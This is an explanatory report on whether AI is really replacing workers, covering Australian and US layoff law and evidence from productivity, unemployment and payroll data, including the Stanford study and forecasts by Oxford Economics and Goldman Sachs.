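Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operations have changed. An employee whose redundancy is not genuine may be able to claim unfair dismissal. The number of calls therefore mattered legally, because it is hard for a bank to argue that it no longer needs 45 people to answer calls while it pays their colleagues overtime to do so.

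The law also requires workplace agreements to include a duty to consult staff about major changes, and employees can have a union represent them. Commonwealth Bank therefore had to discuss its reasons with a union that could compare them with what staff saw at work. Union members could not produce the full call figures, but they could describe the overtime and the team leaders answering phones.

If Commonwealth Bank had not reversed its decision to cut 45 jobs, it would have faced questions at the Fair Work Commission, a tribunal that can order employers to hand over documents. By then it would probably have needed better evidence than the bot's 2,000 calls. The bank may have backed down because of bad publicity as much as the coming hearing, and the commission never ruled on whether the jobs were redundant.

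The same rules constrain Qantas less. An employer usually has to consult only after it has made a definite decision, so Qantas could hold talks with Accenture for months before it had to consult. Outsourcing can also satisfy the redundancy test because the airline no longer needs its own employees to do the work, and it makes little difference whether the real reason was AI or cheaper labor.

Australian courts examine an employer's motives when it may have acted for an illegal reason. Qantas outsourced the work of about 1,700 ground handlers in 2020, saying its reasons were commercial. The law required Qantas to prove that it had not also acted to prevent the workers from taking industrial action, such as a strike. It failed to do so and lost its final appeal in the High Court in 2023. Saving money on wages is legal, however, so a company that cites AI when its real reason is cheaper labor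 would not normally face this test.

### What American employees could find out

In the United States, most employees in the position of those 45 people could not have made their employer justify its decision. Only about 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and employers can generally dismiss the others without giving a reason, so whether calls had gone up or down would not matter legally. Employees could still tell a reporter about the overtime, but the employer would not have to respond.

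The required paperwork would not help much. Federal law requires advance notice only for layoffs of at least 50 people at one site, and the notice need not give a reason. New York's form includes a question about automation, but the employer decides how to answer it. If an employer asks a group of dismissed workers to give up age-discrimination claims, it must give those over 40 a list of the job titles and ages of the people it did and did not select. The list can show that a company dismissed mostly older staff, but not who or what will do their work.

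A union would have more power, because American employers must bargain with unions over the effects of layoffs, and often over the decision itself, and must provide information relevant to the bargaining. A union could therefore ask a bank for its call figures. If the bank refused, the union could complain to the National Labor Relations Board, but such a case can take many months, whereas the Australian bank reversed its decision within about a month.

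American workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade used to be able to apply for retraining and income support, and the US Department of Labor would check whether their employer had moved the work abroad. The department's authority to investigate new applications lapsed in July 2022. An American accounts clerk in a similar position to one at Qantas might now have to rely on former colleagues, or on job advertisements in India, to find out where the work had gone.

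### What Australian unions and the government want

After the Qantas announcement, Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, called for "transparency and genuine consultation". In August 2025 the council had proposed that employers should have to agree with staff on matters such as job security and training before introducing AI. The Finance Sector Union wants its members to have a say in how banks use the technology.

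The government's response to the Qantas cuts was more general. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called AI "an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", and a spokesperson said that employers should train people to use it. Training could help employees whose jobs are changing because of AI, but a Qantas accounts clerk trained in AI would still cost more than one in India.

A rule that applied only to AI or only to offshoring would also give companies a reason to describe their cuts as the other. Governments could avoid this by requiring employers to report who or what will do the work afterwards, and where. Qantas has already disclosed some of this information, while Commonwealth Bank would have had to report that its own staff were still answering the phones.

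National figures may not separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring either. Australia's central bank said in November that AI had not yet led to widespread job losses, but that job advertisements were weakening in occupations more exposed to it. Many of those jobs are office work done on a computer, which is also the easiest kind to send abroad.

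## What productivity and employment data can show

Oxford Economics based its doubts about replacement on national statistics, mainly those on productivity and graduate unemployment, and did not examine individual companies' layoffs.

### The productivity test

If AI takes over a share *s* of all hours and output stays the same, people work only 1 − *s* of the old hours, so output per hour rises by *s*/(1 − *s*). For example, a company that makes the same products with 90 people instead of 100 raises its productivity by 11%.

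Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows 6.9 million unemployed Americans and a 4.0% unemployment rate in November 2026, which implies that about 166 million people had jobs. The table applies the formula to that number, assuming everyone works average hours.

| Jobs that AI takes over | Share of employment | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 (AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2025) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
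| 142,000 (AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2026) | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 1.7 million | 1% | 1.0% |
| 8.3 million | 5% | 5.3% |

If AI had replaced 5% of workers in a single year, economists would almost certainly have noticed the jump in productivity. Had the same replacement been spread over three years, it would still have added about 1.7 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The 55,000 cuts in the briefing would have added about 0.03 points.

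The test still works if the dismissed people quickly find other jobs. Total hours then stay the same, but output rises by whatever those people produce in their new jobs. If AI took over 5% of the work and the people it replaced were half as productive elsewhere, productivity would still rise by 2.5%, while the unemployment rate would barely change.

Productivity could stay flat even if AI replaced some workers, if companies needed many extra hours to install it and correct its mistakes. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found no link between how far large companies had adopted AI and their revenue per employee. They used an AI model to grade each company's adoption from its annual report. Only 11% had built AI deeply into their business by 2025, so few were in a position to replace many people.

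Productivity data cannot show whether AI was the reason for a particular company's layoffs. If a company dismisses 100 of its 1,000 employees and output stays the same, productivity rises 11%, whether AI replaced those employees or they were surplus. Layoffs caused by falling demand would look different because output would drop along with hours worked, but the difference would be too small to see in national figures, since all of a year's AI-attributed cuts amount to 0.03% of employment.

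### Productivity and unemployment in late 2026

US productivity growth has not accelerated. It was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026. AI improved a great deal over that period, so these figures support Oxford Economics' argument.

The briefing described productivity as "weak and volatile" in the US, Japan, the Eurozone and the UK, which was less accurate for the US than for the others. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its US productivity figures for 2024 and 2025 upward, because Americans had worked fewer hours than it had estimated. The revision raised average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

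The description of productivity growth as "volatile" was accurate. Quartz (2026) reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and only 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure. Someone could pick a quarter to support either the claim that AI was transforming the economy or the claim that it was having no effect.

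Revisions to productivity data are also large compared with the layoffs in dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 1.4%. By November the estimate was 2.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). That revision raised the level of productivity by about 0.17%, as much as replacing 290,000 workers would, which is more than the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 2026 combined.

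Running the formula backward gives a rough upper limit on how many jobs AI could have replaced. If replacement accounted for the whole 2.1% productivity gain in the year to the third quarter, AI would have taken over about 3.4 million jobs. But productivity also grows for other reasons, and if it would have grown by 1.5% without AI, the remaining 0.6% corresponds to about 1 million jobs. So AI could not have replaced 5% of workers in that year unless something else was holding productivity down, but the replacement of a few hundred thousand could easily go undetected.

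The unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, which fits the view in the briefing that AI was unlikely to raise it much over the next few years. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the economy also lost 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million over the year. If they had all still been looking for work, the rate would have been about 4.6%.

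Carl Weinberg, an economist Rainey quotes, thinks the economy cannot create many jobs because most people who want one already have one. But employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to offer more pay, and hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. Employers seem instead to want few new workers, which could be because of AI or many other things.

### The argument about graduates

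Unemployment among recent US graduates was 3.9% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It reached 5.5% in March 2025 and fell to about 4.9% by August. Many commentators blamed AI for the rise because junior office staff do the kind of writing, research and analysis that AI does well.

Lichtenberg quotes Oxford Economics as calling the rise in unemployment among new graduates "cyclical rather than structural". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives the reasons. Unemployment among new graduates usually rises more than overall unemployment in a downturn. This time it had roughly followed unemployment among other graduates, and any change in that relationship seemed to have begun before generative AI was widely used. A steadily growing AI effect would also be hard to reconcile with the fall after March 2025.

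The economists then compared countries between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. Graduate unemployment rose most in countries where overall unemployment also rose most, such as Canada and the US. It changed much less in Japan and South Korea, where the job market was steadier.

South Korea may be a poor example of a calm labor market, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, cites evidence that most of the country's fall in youth employment since 2022 came in industries highly exposed to AI, many of which were employing more people in their fifties. A country's graduate unemployment rate can stay steady while youth employment falls in particular industries. South Korea's young population is also shrinking, which would reduce youth employment even without AI.

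The briefing's other explanation was a glut of graduates. Since 2019 the share of people with a university education had risen from 32% to 35% among Americans aged 22 to 27, and by 2024 it had risen from 39% to 45% among people aged 25 to 29 in the Eurozone. If the age groups stayed the same size, there would be 9% more graduates in the US and 15% more in the Eurozone. An increase of that size could easily add a percentage point to graduate unemployment if employers did not create more graduate jobs. But the supply of graduates changes slowly, so it cannot explain why unemployment rose quickly to a peak in March 2025 and then fell.

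More recent data favor the Oxford Economics argument. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the summer of 2026. They thought companies might by then be using enough AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young workers without degrees.

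The official rate leaves out any graduates who had stopped looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not searching for one. This broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it did not rise significantly in 2026 either. The survey includes few recent graduates in any month, so Fairlie and Wu could have missed a small effect.

### The Stanford payroll study

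The best opposing evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The Stanford study used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, far more than any household survey.

They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment in each group by workers' age. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in the most exposed groups at the start, there would have been 110 by the end if employment had grown as it did in the other groups. There were 89, a shortfall of 19%. In July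 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, which makes some rival explanations less likely. If technology companies were shrinking, for example, experienced programmers would probably suffer too. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

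A glut of graduates cannot easily explain this result. More graduates looking for the same jobs would raise the unemployment rate but would not reduce the number of young people working in those jobs. Oxford Economics' supply argument therefore applies to the claim that AI raised graduate unemployment, but not to the Stanford finding.

The finding weakens when the researchers control for education. In their main regression, limited to firms they could follow since 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative decline shrinks to 9 points when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, and to 8 points when they also control for interest rates and remote work. The 8-point estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

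Employers may have been hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a general slowdown in office work. Or AI may mainly affect jobs that graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They cannot tell which explanation is right from payroll records alone.

Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since grown well beyond it. In a shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they also acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, and that estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

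EIG (2025), a study from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that unemployment had risen faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. Brookings notes that Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who wrote it, got broadly the same answer with several measures of exposure. The finding seems to contradict the Stanford study, but EIG (2025) covered workers of all ages, and the government assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Graduates who have never had a job are not assigned to any occupation, so an employer could stop hiring them without raising unemployment in any exposed occupation.

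Iscenko and Millet, whose work Brookings discusses, found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before AI could have caused it.

Even if AI caused the entire Stanford gap, the effect on national productivity would be small. The gap is about 12% of the age group's 2022 employment, and the age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample. If the whole economy resembled the sample, AI would have taken over at most 1.2% of jobs in more than three and a half years. That would raise productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, or less, since people in their early twenties usually produce less than average. So the briefing could be right about productivity even if AI was already making it much harder for some young people to start a career.

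### Looking for AI in occupations

Serdar Ozkan and Nicholas Sullivan, whose St Louis Fed research the briefing discussed, compared each occupation's use of generative AI with its rise in unemployment between 2022 and 2025. Fortune (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring that figure suggests that AI use statistically accounts for about a third of the variation between occupations in how much unemployment rose.

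According to Reason (2025), 45% of people in computer and mathematical occupations used AI, and their unemployment rate rose by 1.2 percentage points. In personal services, fewer than 10% used it, and unemployment rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine that people's reports of their technology use are unreliable. CFO Brew (2025) reports that Ozkan and Sullivan stressed they had found "correlation, not causation".

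The briefing's explanation, budget reallocation, fits the St Louis result less well than it seems to, because that result compares occupations. A company that needs money for AI can cut whichever staff it can best do without, so budget reallocation alone doesn't explain why unemployment would rise most among people who use AI.

Ozkan has since disagreed with Oxford Economics more directly. In the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI*, he said that rising unemployment among recent graduates and people in exposed occupations suggested "fundamental labor market shifts, not merely cyclical fluctuations".

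The Yale Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations across the whole economy. Its researchers explain in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs at greatest risk. They found mostly stability 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They also check how long people from exposed jobs stay unemployed, and Rogelberg reported in February 2026 that this had not changed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's latest update, from October 14, found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment.

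This is good evidence against mass replacement, but the method would miss much of what the Stanford researchers describe. Suppose a company employs ten programmers, two of them in their early twenties. If those two leave and the company hires one experienced programmer, it has nine programmers, none of them in their early twenties. The mix of occupations across the economy hardly changes.

### Why AI may affect hiring first

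AI often saves each worker a little time instead of taking over anyone's whole job. If ten people each save a tenth of their working week, none of them is redundant, but when one leaves, the other nine can cover the work. The easiest way for the company to benefit is to leave the position unfilled.

Shrinking by not replacing everyone who leaves also spares a company severance pay, bad publicity and the risk of dismissing people it later needs. A company with 1,000 employees that normally loses 150 a year can shrink by 5% by replacing only 100 of them, and it can start recruiting again if the AI performs worse than expected. Klarna reduced its staff mostly in this way.

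A hiring slowdown hurts new graduates most because they have no job to keep. In the Stanford data, fewer young people were leaving AI-exposed jobs than in 2022, but the same was true in other occupations, so the gap between them came from hiring. The Dallas Fed likewise found no increase in young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment, although the share of young workers in those jobs had slipped from 16.4% to 15.5% by September 2025. Workers aged 20 to 24 are about 9% of the labor force, so even if everyone in that 0.9-point decline had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.1 points.

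In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) found that US workers highly exposed to AI had become less likely to find a job or switch to a new one, compared with other workers. In *Generative AI*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Egan found that British online vacancies in the most exposed jobs had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed. Egan warns that the most exposed jobs may simply be more sensitive to a slowing economy.

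A hiring slowdown unrelated to AI could also hurt young people in exposed jobs more than others. Many of those jobs require a degree, so people first enter them at 22 or later, and a slowdown would affect these new graduates most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21. They found similar gaps, which suggests that the timing of graduation doesn't fully explain the pattern.

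Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in California in jobs exposed to AI. But in a British survey that Egan mentions, 23% of firms used AI, and only 4% of those, or about 1% of all firms, said it had led them to reduce their workforce.

Executives expect the gradual change to continue. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they predicted that AI would reduce their headcount by 0.7% over three years. Across the US workforce, that would be about 1.2 million jobs, or 32,000 a month, roughly 2% of the job losses in a typical month. Most companies could shrink by 0.7% in three years without dismissing anyone. If the executives are right, AI will reduce employment by more than the count of AI-attributed layoffs implies, and companies will never announce much of the reduction.

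### AI or the business cycle

Research from Goldman Sachs suggests that a weak economy and AI often contribute to layoffs together, whereas Oxford Economics treated them as competing explanations. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes an October note in which the bank's economist Joseph Briggs examined decades of data on technology and jobs. He found that companies tended to automate work and cut staff when the economy slowed, and did so much less in good times.

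Briggs's clearest evidence is the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. That share stayed roughly stable while the economy was growing, but it fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterward. He also looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. Employment in those occupations fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose.

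Part of this may have nothing to do with automation. Factories employ many people in routine jobs and suffer badly in most recessions, so those jobs would decline in steps even if companies automated at a constant pace. But an ordinary downturn would not explain why the jobs didn't come back.

If Briggs is right, the briefing's comparison of countries is not evidence against AI as a cause of graduate unemployment. That unemployment would rise most in weak economies whether AI had no effect or companies waited for a slump before using it to replace junior staff. The difference would appear once business improved, when employers would hire young people again if they had only cut back for the downturn, but not if they had automated the work.

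The evidence is mixed. Graduate unemployment fell after March 2025 and did not spike in the summer of 2026, but the Stanford gap kept widening. The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared, so the pattern Briggs describes has not been properly tested with AI. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Rogelberg that a recession would be AI's next big test in the job market.

This also makes AI washing harder to define. A company might lose sales, dismiss 100 clerks and give their work to software it could have bought two years earlier. The drop in sales would have made it dismiss the clerks sooner, and because of the software it would not hire clerks again later. If it told investors only about the software, it would be hiding the drop in sales, but AI would still be a cause of the permanent loss of those jobs.

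Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of US workers, or 15 million people. Over ten years that averages 125,000 a month, almost ten times the monthly number of AI-attributed cuts in 2026. If half of them lost their jobs in a single two-year recession, that period would average more than 300,000 a month.

### What mass unemployment would require

In March 2026 Oxford Economics argued that AI would cause mass unemployment only if it produced huge productivity gains and mainly replaced workers instead of helping them do more. Even if the 3% gain the firm expects over the next decade came entirely from replacing workers, with no increase in output, AI would eliminate 2.9% of jobs, or about 4.8 million. That is 40,000 a month, which the US job market could probably absorb.

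Goldman's forecast assumes a productivity gain of 15%, five times as large. If that gain came entirely from replacing workers, 13% of jobs would go to AI. Briggs's estimate of 9% therefore assumes that a good part of the gain comes from people producing more. The two firms disagree less about how AI affects jobs than about how productive it will make the economy, and productivity data for 2026 are too noisy to show which is closer. A 3% gain over ten years adds 0.3 points to annual growth and a 15% gain adds 1.4, but annual growth has varied by nearly a point since 2024.

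Oxford Economics also expected governments and central banks to respond if AI lowered inflation and left many people without work. They would probably spend more and cut interest rates, which would create jobs elsewhere. That response would be harder at the end of 2026, with US inflation at 3.7%, because central banks can cut rates much more freely when inflation is already low.
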